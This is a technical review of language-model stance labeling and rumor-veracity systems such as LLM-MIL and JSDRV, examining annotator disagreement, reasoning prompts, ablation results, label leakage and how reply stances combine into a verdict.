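There appear to be no published rumor-stance scores for models released in 2026, so the available numbers describe older models. Some new rumor systems don't use a large language model to label stance. *Effective and Efficient Rumor Assertion Over Large-Scale Social Networks (Technical Report)* (2026) uses a small DeBERTa model, a design from 2021, to label the stance of comments, without training it further on rumor data. That model groups disagreement and questioning into one category, separate from agreement, so its output can't distinguish a user who rejects a rumor from one who asks for a source.

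### Why denials and questions are hard

Denials are hard to label accurately partly because they are rare. The extended RumourEval data of Yang and colleagues has 441 denials and 4,972 other posts. If a model found 60% of the denials and wrongly labeled 10% of the other posts as denials, it would correctly label 265 denials and mislabel 497 other posts. Its F1 on denials would be 0.44, and about two-thirds of the posts it showed to a fact-checker as denials would be mislabeled. If the prompt asked for reasons, the model would also give a reason for each of these wrong labels.

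In SCRum-9, 34.5% of replies are denials, probably because fact-checkers mostly write about claims that turn out to be false. The same hypothetical model would have an F1 of 0.67 for "deny" there without being any better at reading replies. Scores for "deny" from different datasets therefore can't be compared directly. A system chosen for its results on widely disputed claims may perform worse than expected in the first hours of a breaking story, when few replies are denials.

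Questions are even rarer than denials. Li and colleagues counted 347 in SCRum-9 (4.6%), with between 29 and 53 in each language, so a few mistakes noticeably change the score for that language. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because questions and denials are about equally common in Yang and colleagues' data, and ChatGPT did far better on questions. Many questions contain a recognizable sign, such as a question mark or a request for a source, while a denial can be a joke, a correction or a link to another story.

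A reply's form can also be misleading. Under the SCRum-9 guidelines, annotators had to label sarcastic support as rejecting, and not label rhetorical questions as questioning, since the people who ask them expect no answer. "Since when do bridges collapse without a single photo?" has a question mark and mentions evidence, but the writer is denying the rumor. The models' prompt did not include these rules. It described a query as a reply that asks for "more information", whereas the annotators looked for requests for evidence or confirmation. Under the prompt's definition, "Was anyone hurt?" is a query, but an annotator would probably have called it a comment. Some of the models' apparent mistakes could therefore be correct answers to a slightly different task. Adding the annotators' rules to the prompt would be an easy way to find out how many.

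LLM-MIL did worse on questions than some versions of the system without ChatGPT's explanations. Yang and colleagues suspect that posts full of doubt give a language model few clear clues, so it makes up unreliable explanations, but they did not read the explanations to check this.

### When annotators disagree

For SCRum-9, two native speakers labeled each reply, and a third was called in when they disagreed. Annotators rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and had to name a second choice if they gave 3 or less, unless they felt too uncertain to pick one. All had been trained and had passed a trial on 60 English examples. Even so, Li and colleagues report that their first choices agreed only 55% of the time, ranging from 40% in German to 62% in French. Annotators named a second choice in 26% of all annotations.

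When people hesitated between two labels, they most often chose confirming or rejecting first, with commenting as the alternative. So they were unsure whether a reply takes a position at all, which was also difficult for GPT-4.

The screenshot of the annotation tool shows a Portuguese post that quotes the head of Pfizer as saying that two vaccine doses offer very limited protection, and calls the vaccine garbage juice. The reply, in translation, is about the enormous amount of money going to the laboratories. One reader could label the reply as confirming the post, because its writer shares the post's contempt for vaccine makers. Another could label it a comment, because drug companies' profits have no bearing on whether the quotation is real. Both explanations describe the reply fairly, but they lead to different labels.

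A dataset still needs one label per reply for scoring. Li and colleagues use the majority vote, and if there is no majority, they pick one of the annotators' labels at random. Grading explanations by whether their label matches a randomly picked one would penalize some good explanations and reward others by luck. It would be fairer to check whether an explanation supports a label that at least one careful annotator chose, and whether it mentions the ambiguity. Whichever label the reply about Pfizer gets, a fact-checker could use an explanation that says the writer seems sympathetic to the post but never addresses whether the quotation is accurate.

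Li and colleagues rescored the models, this time also accepting the annotators' second choice as correct. Gemma's score in English rose from 0.570 to 0.676, and the other models improved too. They take this as a sign that the models' answers reflect human uncertainty and are not simply wrong. That may be true, but accepting two answers makes the test easier for any system. Even XLM-R, which had been trained unsuccessfully on RumourEval, rose from 0.344 to 0.419. A stronger test would check whether the models choose the annotators' second label more often than chance.

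Models can also handle ambiguous posts in opposite ways. When annotators were unsure whether a post took a position or was just a comment, DeepSeek without examples tended to label it a comment, while XLM-R, after training on DeepSeek's artificial replies, more often labeled it as confirming or rejecting. Each artificial reply had been written to express a particular stance, which may have biased XLM-R toward finding clearer positions than real users take. Two systems with similar overall scores could therefore give a fact-checker quite different labels for the same thread.

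### Does writing a reason improve the label?

To test whether asking for a reason improves the labels, an experiment has to use the same model and the same posts with and without reasoning, and change nothing else. Few published comparisons come close to this, and none of those below used rumor threads. They cover opinions on topics such as abortion, Covid-19 measures and company mergers, as well as political conversations on Truth Social. The scores are averages of F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, and can be compared within a row but not between papers.

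| Source | Model (year) | Posts | Examples in prompt | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taranukhin and colleagues | Vicuna 13B (2023) | 2016 tweets | none | 46.4 | 52.4 |
| Taranukhin and colleagues | Vicuna 13B (2023) | 2016 tweets | six | 52.5 | 64.3 |
| Taranukhin and colleagues | LLaMA 65B (2023) | 2016 tweets | none | 45.8 | 53.3 |
| Taranukhin and colleagues | LLaMA 65B (2023) | 2016 tweets | six | 58.3 | 68.5 |
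| Ma and colleagues | Mistral 7B (2023) | 2016 tweets | none | 70.7 | 76.4 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama 2 7B (2023) | 2016 tweets | none | 58.0 | 73.7 |
| Ameen and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | Truth Social | some | 62.2 | 78.3 |
| Ameen and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Truth Social | some | 67.4 | 67.7 |
| Ameen and colleagues | o3 (2025) | Truth Social | some | 32.6 | 31.8 |
| Beck and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B (2025) | 2016 tweets | none | 62.5 | 53.5 |
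| Beck and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B (2025) | Covid-19 tweets, English | none | 65.1 | 55.3 |
| Beck and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B (2025) | merger tweets | none | 60.3 | 58.8 |

The Stance Reasoner experiments best separate the effect of examples from the effect of reasoning. For LLaMA 65B, six examples without reasoning added 12.5 points, and reasoning without examples added 7.5. Adding reasoning to the examples raised the score by another 10.2 points, so reasoning helped more when the prompt included examples of good reasons.

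Asking for reasoning without giving examples could lower a model's score sharply. On tweets about mergers, telling Vicuna to think step by step lowered its score from 65.7 to 35.1. When the prompt included examples, reasoning raised it from 64.7 to 69.8. The effect also differed widely between topics, which average scores don't show. For LLaMA without examples, reasoning raised the score on atheism from 57.9 to 70.8 but lowered it on abortion from 66.3 to 47.2.

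The complete Stance Reasoner takes a vote over five answers. It scored 72.6 with LLaMA and 65.9 with Vicuna, which is 4.1 and 1.6 points more than a single answer with examples and reasoning. Voting accounts for only part of this gain, because the complete system also uses more carefully chosen examples. Reasoning therefore accounts for only part of the improvement of almost 27 points over the plain LLaMA prompt.

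Chain of Stance raised the scores of all four models that Ma and colleagues tested, by between 5.8 and 15.7 points. Llama 2, which scored lowest without it, gained the most. But the method's steps also draw out background information, which could help by itself. Beck and colleagues found that a general description of the topic raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on the 2016 tweets from 62.5 to 67.2, while a chain-of-thought prompt without the description lowered it to 53.5. Ma and colleagues also list settings for fine-tuning their models, so the prompt alone may not account for their scores.

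TruthStance, the Truth Social dataset of Ameen and colleagues, gives a cleaner comparison for newer models. It has about 750 comments that people labeled as for, against or neutral toward the message they answer. In an initial sample, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.76, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Every model answered three times under every prompt, and the majority answer became its label, so voting can't explain the differences.

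Gemini gained 16 points from the added reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3 gained almost nothing. With a reasoning prompt and no examples, o3 scored 67.1, but with examples it fell to about 32, whether or not the prompt asked for reasoning. Its accuracy with examples was around 42%, although always answering "for" would have been right about 60% of the time. Something in the examples or the answer format seems to have caused the drop. OpenAI trained o3 to reason before it answers, so the prompt that didn't ask for reasoning did not really test how o3 performs without it. An ordinary classifier trained on the same comments scored 67.4, about the same as DeepSeek-V3 and just above o3's best score.

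Beck and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that asking for reasoning can make labels worse. All four of their models scored lower with chain-of-thought prompts on the 2016 tweets, the English Covid-19 tweets and the merger tweets, though by widely varying amounts. On a set of German Covid-19 tweets, GPT-OSS-20B scored about 45 with or without these prompts. GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model, which could explain why an instruction to reason doesn't help it, but not why its score would drop by nine or ten points on other tweets.

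Reasoning raised scores on the 2016 tweets in 2024 and lowered them in 2026. The studies used different models and also calculated their scores differently. Taranukhin and colleagues and Ma and colleagues average the F1 for "favor" and "against" and leave out "none", while Beck and colleagues include it. If reasoning leads a model to read a hidden opinion into a neutral tweet, the error lowers a score that includes "none" by more. Beck and colleagues saw that kind of error when they added background notes to the prompt, though they don't report whether reasoning also caused it.

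A prompt that asks what a reply implies about a rumor encourages the model to find an implication. The model may then catch more sarcastic denials but also mislabel harmless remarks as support. This risk matters because about two-thirds of the replies in RumourEval data are comments. Letting the model check its own label might reduce the problem. When Beck and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B review its answers, its score on the German tweets rose from 45.2 to 51.6, mostly because it changed labels to neutral, which was correct for 80% of those tweets. On rumor threads, the same kind of change could remove some of the few real denials.

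A fact-checking team would have to compare the prompts on a few hundred of its own labeled replies, checking the F1 for each label as well as the average. If reasoning makes the labels worse, the team can ask for the label before the explanation, though the explanation will then have played no part in choosing the label.

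## Do stance explanations help a system judge whether a rumor is true?

In the most direct published test, a system called LLM-MIL labeled stances less accurately without ChatGPT's explanations but judged rumors almost as well, at least by the more trustworthy of two scores. Yang and colleagues published LLM-MIL in April 2025. JSDRV, a 2024 system from the same group, uses explanations to choose its own training data, but no experiment shows how much they help there.

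There are reasons to expect explanations to help more. A small classifier may get nothing useful from "Sure, and the tunnel has turned to cheese", but it can easily learn to use an explanation that the author is mocking the claim. *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026), a paper on election rumors, lists reasoning by language models, the structure of the conversation and the diversity of stances in it among the ingredients of the best current rumor detectors.

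### Learning stances from veracity labels

Stance labels take more work to produce than veracity labels because someone has to read every reply, while one veracity label covers a whole thread. LLM-MIL therefore learns stances from veracity labels, using multiple instance learning (MIL), in which training examples come in groups called bags and only the bags have labels. For example, given many documents marked positive or negative, a program can learn which sentences tend to make a document positive, even though nobody marked the sentences. In LLM-MIL, the bag is a thread, the examples are its posts, and the label is the veracity of the claim.

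*A Weakly Supervised Propagation Model for Rumor Verification and Stance Detection* (2022), an earlier paper by the same group, introduced this approach without using stance explanations. The approach is based on the idea that false claims attract more denials than true ones. Replies such as "No he has not" therefore help a program recognize false claims, and the program can then treat those replies as denials.

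However, a post can be typical of false rumors without denying anything. The best version of LLM-MIL learns from 6,425 PHEME threads about nine news events. *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) lists the veracity labels for each event. One story, that the musician Prince would perform in Toronto, accounts for 222 of the 638 threads about false rumors and none of the threads about true ones. A program could learn to treat any post about Prince as a sign of a false rumor, and then count an excited fan's reply as a denial. Kochkina and colleagues guarded against this by testing their system on each event after training it on the others. Yang and colleagues did not test LLM-MIL this way.

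### Sixteen classifiers

Multiple instance learning normally uses the same two labels for the bags and for the examples in them. Rumors (the bags) have four veracity labels and posts (the examples) have four stances, so Yang and colleagues split the problem into 4 × 4 = 16 yes-or-no classifiers. Each classifier targets one pair of veracity and stance labels, such as false and deny, or true and support. The Weibo data has only two veracity labels, so it needs eight classifiers.

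The false–deny classifier assigns a probability to every post in a thread and combines these into one probability for the claim. Training adjusts the classifier to bring this combined probability closer to 1 for false claims and closer to 0 for all others. In the PHEME data, 638 claims are labeled false and the other 5,787 are not.

The correct answer depends only on the veracity half of the pair, so the false–deny and false–support classifiers learn from the same answers. Nothing in the published training formula makes one respond to denials and the other to support. The explanations could do this if each classifier received texts about its own stance. But LLM-MIL still labels stances fairly well without explanations, so something else must connect the classifiers to the stances. It might be the tuning, for which Yang and colleagues set aside 30% of the test data, but they do not explain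 it.

### How the explanations enter the calculation

The calculation below takes place in each of the 16 classifiers. A vector is a list of numbers that represents a text.

1. ChatGPT writes an explanation for each post, using a prompt that names a stance and a veracity label.
2. Sentence-BERT, a small language model, turns post i into a vector hᵢ. The system mixes this with the vectors of neighboring posts, meaning the post it answers and the replies to it: h′ᵢ = ρhᵢ + (1 − ρ) Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ. The number ρ sets how much of the original vector remains, and the weights αᵢⱼ are larger for neighbors with similar vectors.
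3. BERT turns the explanation into a second vector, eᵢ. The system joins the two end to end: h̃ᵢ = h′ᵢ ⊕ eᵢ. For example, (0.2, 0.5) ⊕ (0.9, 0.1) = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.1).
4. The classifier calculates the probability that the post has the target stance: pᵢ = softmax(W₁h̃ᵢ + W₂h′_c + b). Here h′_c is the vector of the claim, training sets the values of W₁, W₂ and b, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
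5. The system averages this probability with those of the neighboring posts: p̃ᵢ = λpᵢ + (1 − λ) Σⱼ αᵢⱼpⱼ.
6. Each post receives a weight δᵢ = exp(eᵢ · h_c) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ · h_c), and the probability for the claim is the weighted sum Σᵢ δᵢp̃ᵢ.

The explanation therefore affects the result in two places. It helps determine the post's stance in step 4, and it alone determines how the post's weight differs from that of other posts in step 6.

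Suppose the false–deny classifier has reached step 6 with three replies to the rumor about the Harbor Bridge. "No it hasn't, I drove across ten minutes ago" has a probability of 0.9, "Who is reporting this?" has 0.2, and "I always hated that bridge" has 0.1. With equal weights, the claim would get (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.4. If the explanations lead to weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the result rises to 0.63 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.68, which favors the view that the rumor is false.

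This is useful if the explanations give the driver's reply a high weight because it contains first-hand evidence. But the weight depends on how closely the explanation's vector matches the claim's vector, and no step checks whether the explanation is correct. A reply could therefore get a high weight even if its explanation misreads it.

Step 5 can also understate disagreement. With λ = 0.7, the value Yang and colleagues give for training, a post with a 0.9 probability of denying the rumor drops to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 if its only neighbor has a probability of 0.1. A lone denial among posts that support the rumor therefore counts for less, even when it is correct.

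Finally, the system combines the classifiers' results into a weighted sum for each label. The score for "false" uses the four classifiers whose pair includes "false", and the score for "deny" uses the four whose pair includes "deny". The weights depend partly on another ChatGPT text, which explains the claim's veracity. Across the 100 claims Yang and colleagues sampled, the true–support and false–deny classifiers had high average weights, which fits the idea that support points to true rumors and denial to false ones.

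### Removing the explanations

Yang and colleagues ran an ablation, in which they removed or replaced one part of the system at a time to see what each contributes. They ran the tests on RumorEval2019-S, their extended version of the RumourEval data.

| Version of LLM-MIL | Stance micro-F1 | Stance macro-F1 | Rumor micro-F1 | Rumor macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.725 | 0.600 | 0.848 | 0.802 |
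| No explanation vectors | 0.692 | 0.562 | 0.819 | 0.798 |
| No post vectors from step 2 | 0.693 | 0.566 | 0.832 | 0.800 |
| Equal weights in step 6 | 0.685 | 0.555 | 0.822 | 0.795 |
| Equal weights for the 16 classifiers | 0.672 | 0.548 | 0.814 | 0.771 |

Removing the explanations lowers both stance scores by more than three points. For rumors, it lowers micro-F1 by 2.9 points but macro-F1 by only 0.4, so how much the explanations seem to help depends on which score is used.

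The rumor macro-F1 is safer to use than the micro-F1, which cannot be right as reported. When every claim has one correct label and gets one prediction, micro-F1 is a weighted average of the F1 scores for the individual labels, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of them. The complete system scores 0.840 for true rumors, 0.812 for unverified ones, 0.779 for false ones and 0.777 for non-rumors, but its reported micro-F1 is 0.848. The discrepancy is larger for ChatGPT without training, whose micro-F1 is 0.756 but whose highest label score is 0.678. Either Yang and colleagues calculated micro-F1 differently or the table contains errors. The macro-F1 equals the average of the four label scores, and the stance figures pass both checks.

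A drop of 0.4 points is too small to mean much, because chance alone could account for it. The test set has 397 claims, and fewer than 300 remain after 30% are set aside for tuning. Yang and colleagues also publish only one score for each version, with no range over repeated runs.

The loss in stance accuracy is more convincing, but it doesn't show that the explanations help because of their reasoning. Removing them also removes everything else ChatGPT adds to a post, such as a clearer paraphrase or knowledge of the event. A better test would replace each explanation with a plain paraphrase of the post by ChatGPT, or with the explanation of a different post. If the paraphrases worked as well, the benefit would come from restating the post rather than explaining its stance.

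The paper's description of the ablation overstates some effects. According to the text, giving the 16 classifiers equal weights lowers the rumor micro-F1 by about 21%, but the table shows a drop from 0.848 to 0.814, or 4%.

PLAN, a rumor detector from 2020, learns from the posts and the interactions between them, without stance explanations. It had a rumor macro-F1 of 0.792 in the same comparison, one point below LLM-MIL. This suggests that a system can get most of the information it needs to recognize these rumors without explanations.

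### Other versions without explanations

Yang and colleagues also built two versions of their system that use no explanations. In BU-MILE, information flows up the conversation from replies to the claim, and in TD-MILE it flows down. The table compares their stance scores with those of LLM-MIL. For the two English test sets, all three systems were trained on PHEME.

| Test set | System | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | F1 on denials | F1 on questions |
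|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RumorEval2019-S | BU-MILE | 0.685 | 0.596 | 0.482 | 0.589 |
| RumorEval2019-S | TD-MILE | 0.694 | 0.543 | 0.298 | 0.536 |
| RumorEval2019-S | LLM-MIL | 0.725 | 0.600 | 0.482 | 0.567 |
| SemEval-8 | BU-MILE | 0.679 | 0.530 | 0.297 | 0.587 |
| SemEval-8 | TD-MILE | 0.680 | 0.506 | 0.209 | 0.497 |
| SemEval-8 | LLM-MIL | 0.708 | 0.512 | 0.218 | 0.464 |
| Weibo | BU-MILE | 0.680 | 0.573 | 0.380 | 0.606 |
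| Weibo | TD-MILE | 0.683 | 0.574 | 0.382 | 0.609 |
| Weibo | LLM-MIL | 0.699 | 0.570 | 0.389 | 0.574 |

LLM-MIL has the best micro-F1 on all three datasets, but that score depends mostly on how well a system identifies comments. By macro-F1, LLM-MIL is barely ahead of BU-MILE on RumorEval2019-S and behind it on the other two datasets. On SemEval-8, BU-MILE is also much better at finding denials and questions, the replies a fact-checker most wants to see.

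The three systems differ in more than the explanations, so this comparison isolates their effect less well than the ablation does. On RumorEval2019-S, removing the explanations from LLM-MIL changes the macro-F1 by 3.8 points, less than the 5.3-point change from reversing the direction in which information flows.

SemEval-8 is also not an independent test. It appears to be RumorEval2019-S without the non-rumor threads, and it has 297 rumors, the same number as the 2017 training data of Derczynski and colleagues. Yet LLM-MIL's F1 on unverified rumors is higher than TD-MILE's on RumorEval2019-S (0.812 against 0.738) and lower on SemEval-8 (0.771 against 0.836). If explanations reliably helped with unverified rumors, leaving out the non-rumor threads should not turn the improvement into a loss.

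### The last call from flight 4U9525

LLM-MIL scores lower than BU-MILE on questions in all three test sets. To see what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues randomly picked a misjudged claim and examined its explanations. The claim was that "Emergency Emergency" was the final distress call from the cockpit of Germanwings flight 4U9525, which crashed in the French Alps in March 2015. The claim was false, but LLM-MIL judged it true.

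Yang and colleagues judged most of the explanations reliable, and LLM-MIL labeled most of the replies correctly. The main problem was with replies from people who looked for evidence without rejecting the claim. ChatGPT's explanations treated two of these replies as support. In an invented example, someone who replies "Has anyone released the recording?" may be assuming that a call took place, or may doubt it and want proof. An explanation that mentions only the assumption treats the question as support for the rumor.

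In two other replies, they noticed that ChatGPT tended to treat the stance as questioning when a reply contained several questions. That can also be a mistake if the questions are rhetorical.

This single example shows that a system can label most replies correctly and still misjudge the claim, but not how often such labeling errors occur or whether they caused the wrong verdict. Weighting posts by their explanations makes a wrong verdict more likely if the misread replies receive high weights. In longer threads, other posts may make up for such errors. When Yang and colleagues deleted posts at random, LLM-MIL's micro-F1 began to decline only once about 30% were gone.

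### Which veracity label goes into the prompt?

Yang and colleagues' error analysis also seems inconsistent with their printed prompt. They describe ChatGPT as deciding that a post supports the claim or asks a question, but the prompt already supplies the stance.

The prompt also includes a veracity label. The correct label is available during training, but during testing the system has to predict it, and Yang and colleagues don't say which label they use in the prompt instead.

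The test would be worthless if ChatGPT were given the correct label before writing its explanations. Told that the bridge rumor is false, it might write, "The reply challenges a false report by offering first-hand evidence." LLM-MIL would then only have to detect the word "false" to judge the claim correctly. An explanation that merely restates the answer makes the answer easier to predict without explaining anything. *RORA* (2024), a paper on evaluating explanations, calls this problem label leakage and found that existing evaluation methods are highly sensitive to it.

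The scores suggest that LLM-MIL did not receive the correct labels in this way. A classifier that could find the answer in the explanations should judge nearly every claim correctly and do much worse without them. LLM-MIL's macro-F1 was 0.802 with the explanations and hardly changed when they were removed.

Another possibility is that each of the 16 classifiers received explanations written for its own pair. The false–deny classifier would always get an explanation of why the post denies a false rumor, whatever the post and the claim were. The words "false" and "deny" would not leak the answer, because they would appear for every post. The classifier would have to learn from how well the rest of the explanation fits. An explanation of why "I always hated that bridge" denies the collapse would probably sound forced, and BERT's vector might reflect that.

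This is the most sensible way to use such a prompt, but the published formulas don't show whether Yang and colleagues used it. The formulas number the explanation vectors by classifier, which is consistent with this method, but they don't number the explanations themselves. The method would also require almost 1.1 million explanations for Twitter15, one of the smaller training sets, because it has 68,026 posts and each would need 16. Yang and colleagues report that training on Twitter15 took 2 hours and 45 minutes on one graphics processor, but they don't say whether this includes the time ChatGPT took to write the explanations.

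They could also have filled in labels that the system had predicted in an earlier round. This would not leak the answer, but a mistake could reinforce itself. If the system first judged the Germanwings rumor true, ChatGPT would explain how each reply relates to a true rumor, and these explanations would make the system more likely to reach the same verdict in the next round.

Leaving labels out of the prompt can also make explanations worse. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) found that models wrote better explanations when they had the predicted label than when they had only the input. This supports including a predicted stance in the prompt, but not the correct veracity. Rerunning LLM-MIL without a veracity label in the prompt would show how much its performance depends on that label.

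Even that would not remove all outside information, because ChatGPT may already know how these rumors turned out and include this in an explanation.

### Test rumors in the training data

The test rumors may also have leaked in a more ordinary way, through the training data. Kochkina and colleagues explain that the RumourEval threads with stance labels are a subset of the 6,425 PHEME threads. The training set of LLM-MIL also has 6,425 threads, with the same veracity labels in the same proportions as PHEME, and so does the largest training set of JSDRV. Neither paper mentions removing the test threads, so LLM-MIL may have been trained on the veracity labels of all 297 test rumors.

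Such overlaps can inflate scores considerably. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a paper about pitfalls in security research with language models, describes an experiment in which researchers added 20% to 100% of the test data to the training data of models that look for weaknesses in computer code. The models' F1 scores rose almost linearly with the amount of leaked data.

Training on rumors that are also in the test set seems to have had little effect on LLM-MIL's rumor scores. Its rumor macro-F1 on RumorEval2019-S was 0.802 after training on PHEME, 0.783 after training on Twitter15, and 0.789 after training on Twitter16. Unless Twitter15 and Twitter16 also contain the test rumors, PHEME's overlap with the test set can account for at most about two points. PHEME also has far more claims than either of them, which could explain the difference by itself.

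### JSDRV uses explanations as a filter

JSDRV, the 2024 system, uses explanations to decide which automatically labeled posts are good enough to learn from. It doesn't feed the explanations to a classifier that judges the rumor. Its two language models are copies of the small Llama 2, so its results are mostly of historical interest.

Yang and colleagues start with veracity labels for half of the training claims and no stance labels for the posts. They first train the stance model on P-Stance, a collection of political tweets with human stance labels, and the rumor model on the claims that have veracity labels. Then the system repeats a cycle:

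1. It picks a claim and some of its replies. For each pick, there is a 30% chance that it takes the next reply in order of time and a 70% chance that it takes one at random.
2. The stance model labels each reply and writes a reason.
3. A small neural network, the selector, keeps or discards each labeled reply.
4. The rumor model judges the claim from the replies that remain, and another selector decides whether to keep the claim as a training example.
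5. The result determines a reward, which changes the selectors' future choices.
6. Both language models learn from the examples that the selectors kept.

The selector's input is s = [c, C, E], where c is the vector of the current claim or post, C is the average vector of the examples kept so far, and E is the vector of the model's explanation. The selector calculates σ(w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · s)). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, σ turns the result into a probability, and training sets the weights w₁ and w₂. If the probability of keeping a reply is 0.8, the system keeps it four times out of five.

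The input has no separate field for the stance label, so the selector receives the label only to the extent that the explanation reveals it. In principle, the selector could learn that vague explanations often accompany wrong labels and discard those examples. User 5's reply in the Ottawa thread, which the model labeled "support" because of the user's concern, would be a good candidate for removal.

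However, the reward does not measure whether an explanation supports its stance label. For a claim with a human veracity label, it compares the rumor model's prediction with that label. For other claims, it compares the stances of the selected replies with the typical stances under labeled claims of the same predicted veracity. The second comparison can reward a mistake. If the rumor model wrongly judges the bridge rumor true, the selector gets a higher reward for keeping supporting replies and discarding the driver's denial, because the remaining stances resemble those under true rumors.

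A more basic problem is that the printed reward formula can never give a negative reward. It takes the cosine similarity of two probability distributions and keeps only the sign (1 for positive, 0 for zero and −1 for negative), but probabilities are never negative, so the cosine can't be either. Suppose a claim is true, and the rumor model gives "true" a probability of 0.1, "false" 0.7, and the other two labels 0.1 each. The cosine is 0.1 / √0.52, or about 0.14, so this badly wrong prediction would get the full reward of 1. The selection process is also supposed to stop after 100 rewards of 1 in a row, which would happen almost at once. The actual program presumably calculates the reward differently, but the paper doesn't explain how.

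The reasons are not used again in reaching the verdict. In the printed example, the rumor model receives the posts and their stance labels but not the reasons.

### What JSDRV's results can show

The table gives JSDRV's macro-F1 on Yang and colleagues' extended RumourEval data, which they call RumorEval-S there. Every version except zero-shot Llama 2 learned from PHEME.

| Version | Stance macro-F1 | Rumor macro-F1 |
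|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, zero-shot | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| JSDRV, complete | 0.605 | 0.804 |
| Without the stance selector | 0.571 | 0.783 |
| Without the veracity selector | 0.573 | 0.790 |
| Without fine-tuning the stance model | 0.578 | 0.790 |
| Without P-Stance training | 0.589 | 0.794 |
| BERT in place of Llama 2 | 0.565 | 0.780 |

JSDRV is far better than Llama 2 alone, especially at judging rumors. Removing the stance selector lowered the stance score by 3.4 points and the rumor score by 2.1, more than removing any other part that Yang and colleagues tested.

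None of these versions shows what the explanations contribute. Removing the selector removes the explanation vectors (E), but it also removes the other two vectors and the system's ability to discard replies. The missing experiment would keep the selector and remove only E from its input. If the scores stayed the same, the selector would be relying on the posts themselves, and the stance model would not need to write explanations.

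The version with BERT comes closest to such a test. BERT is used here as a classifier and doesn't write explanations, so the selector either gets none or gets them from another model. Yang and colleagues don't say which. This version scores 4 points lower on stance and 2.4 points lower on rumors, but BERT is also smaller and older than Llama 2, which could explain the whole drop.

The stance scores of JSDRV (0.605) and LLM-MIL (0.600) don't show whether explanations work better as a filter or as input to a classifier, because the papers describe test sets of different sizes, with 425 claims for JSDRV and 397 for LLM-MIL. The 28 claims missing from the smaller set match the official test threads of the 2017 competition in number and veracity (8 true, 12 false and 8 unverified). But the LLM-MIL paper reports scores for JSDRV that are identical to those in the JSDRV paper to the third decimal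 place, so Yang and colleagues probably copied them without testing JSDRV on the smaller set.

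## How do the stances in a thread become an explained verdict?

Suppose a rumor has drawn three denials and one supporting reply. Bayes' rule is a simple way to turn these stances into a verdict. It starts with the odds that the rumor is false and multiplies them by a factor for each reply. The factor is the share of posts under false rumors that take the reply's stance, divided by the same share under true rumors. The table shows these factors, calculated from the counts that Yang and colleagues give for RumorEval2019-S, excluding unverified rumors and non-rumors.

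| Stance | Posts under true rumors (of 1,815) | Posts under false rumors (of 753) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 302 (16.6%) | 102 (13.5%) | 0.814 |
| Deny | 110 (6.1%) | 88 (11.7%) | 1.928 |
| Question | 156 (8.6%) | 50 (6.6%) | 0.773 |
| Comment | 1,247 (68.7%) | 513 (68.1%) | 0.992 |

The data has 62 false rumors and 137 true ones, so before anyone replies, the odds that a rumor is false are 62/137 = 0.453, a 31% chance. Three denials and one supporting reply change the odds to 0.453 × 1.928³ × 0.814 = 2.64. The probability that the rumor is false is then 2.64 / 3.64, or about 73%.

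If a model misreads one of the denials as support, the odds are only 0.453 × 1.928² × 0.814² = 1.12, and the probability drops to 53%. On Weibo, stances differ more between true and false claims, so each label changes the odds more. With even starting odds, the same mistake there lowers the probability from 81% to 34% and reverses the verdict.

Questions are slightly more common under true rumors in the English data, but on Weibo they are more common under false ones, by a factor of 1.28. A system that treats every question as doubt, and every doubt as a sign of a false rumor, would be wrong about the English threads.

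A denial should also count for less if the label comes from an unreliable model. The hypothetical model from earlier, which finds 60% of denials but mislabels 10% of other posts as denials, would label 15.8% of the posts under false rumors and 13.0% of those under true ones as denials. This lowers the factor from 1.93 to 1.22, so three such labels count for slightly less than one denial that a person labeled correctly.

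### Replies are not independent

The calculation treats each reply as separate evidence, which gives absurd results for long threads. Thirty denials and ten supporting replies, the same ratio as before, would put the odds that the rumor is false at about 20 million to one. Thirty people who deny a rumor have rarely all checked it independently. If the three denials in the short thread all repeat one news report, they should count as roughly one denial, which lowers the probability that the rumor is false from 73% to 42%.

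In *Moderation Matters*, Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why replies resemble each other. People often follow others instead of relying on their own information, which can start a chain reaction called an information cascade. Users with similar preferences also gather around the same claims. In data from Twitter and Weibo, they found distinct groups of users, some of which engaged mostly with false claims and others mostly with true ones.

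Stances also depend on when people post. *Using Gaussian Processes for Rumour Stance Classification in Social Media* (2016) describes a pattern that Procter and colleagues saw repeatedly, in which someone makes a claim, it spreads in different versions, counterclaims appear, and a consensus forms. Three denials posted in the first ten minutes are therefore different evidence from three posted after an official correction.

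Dungs, Aker and colleagues (2018), in *Can Rumour Stance Alone Predict Veracity?*, used the order of the stances, not the words of the posts, to predict whether a rumor was true. They trained one hidden Markov model on true rumors and another on false ones. In such a model, a conversation moves through hidden states, each with its own probabilities for support, denial, questions and comments. They then labeled a new rumor true or false according to which model gave its sequence of stances the higher probability.

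They tested this on 173 rumors from five news events, each time training on four events and testing on the fifth. Using only the order of the stances, the system had an F1 of 0.756. Adding the time of each tweet raised it to 0.804. A classifier that combined the percentage of each stance with 33 other features scored 0.557.

However, the published results show that this F1 measures only how well a system finds true rumors. We can infer from the precision and recall that the version without times recognized 62 of 81 true rumors and 71 of 92 false ones, while the version with times recognized 78 true rumors but only 57 false ones. The version without times would therefore be more useful for finding false rumors, despite its lower F1.

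The early detection result has the same problem. With only the first five tweets of each rumor, the better version scored 0.618, but a program that called every rumor true would score 0.638. Dungs and colleagues also used stance labels assigned by people, although *Fake News Detection using Stance Classification* (2019) notes that automatic labels lowered their results only marginally.

### A verdict that cites the BBC

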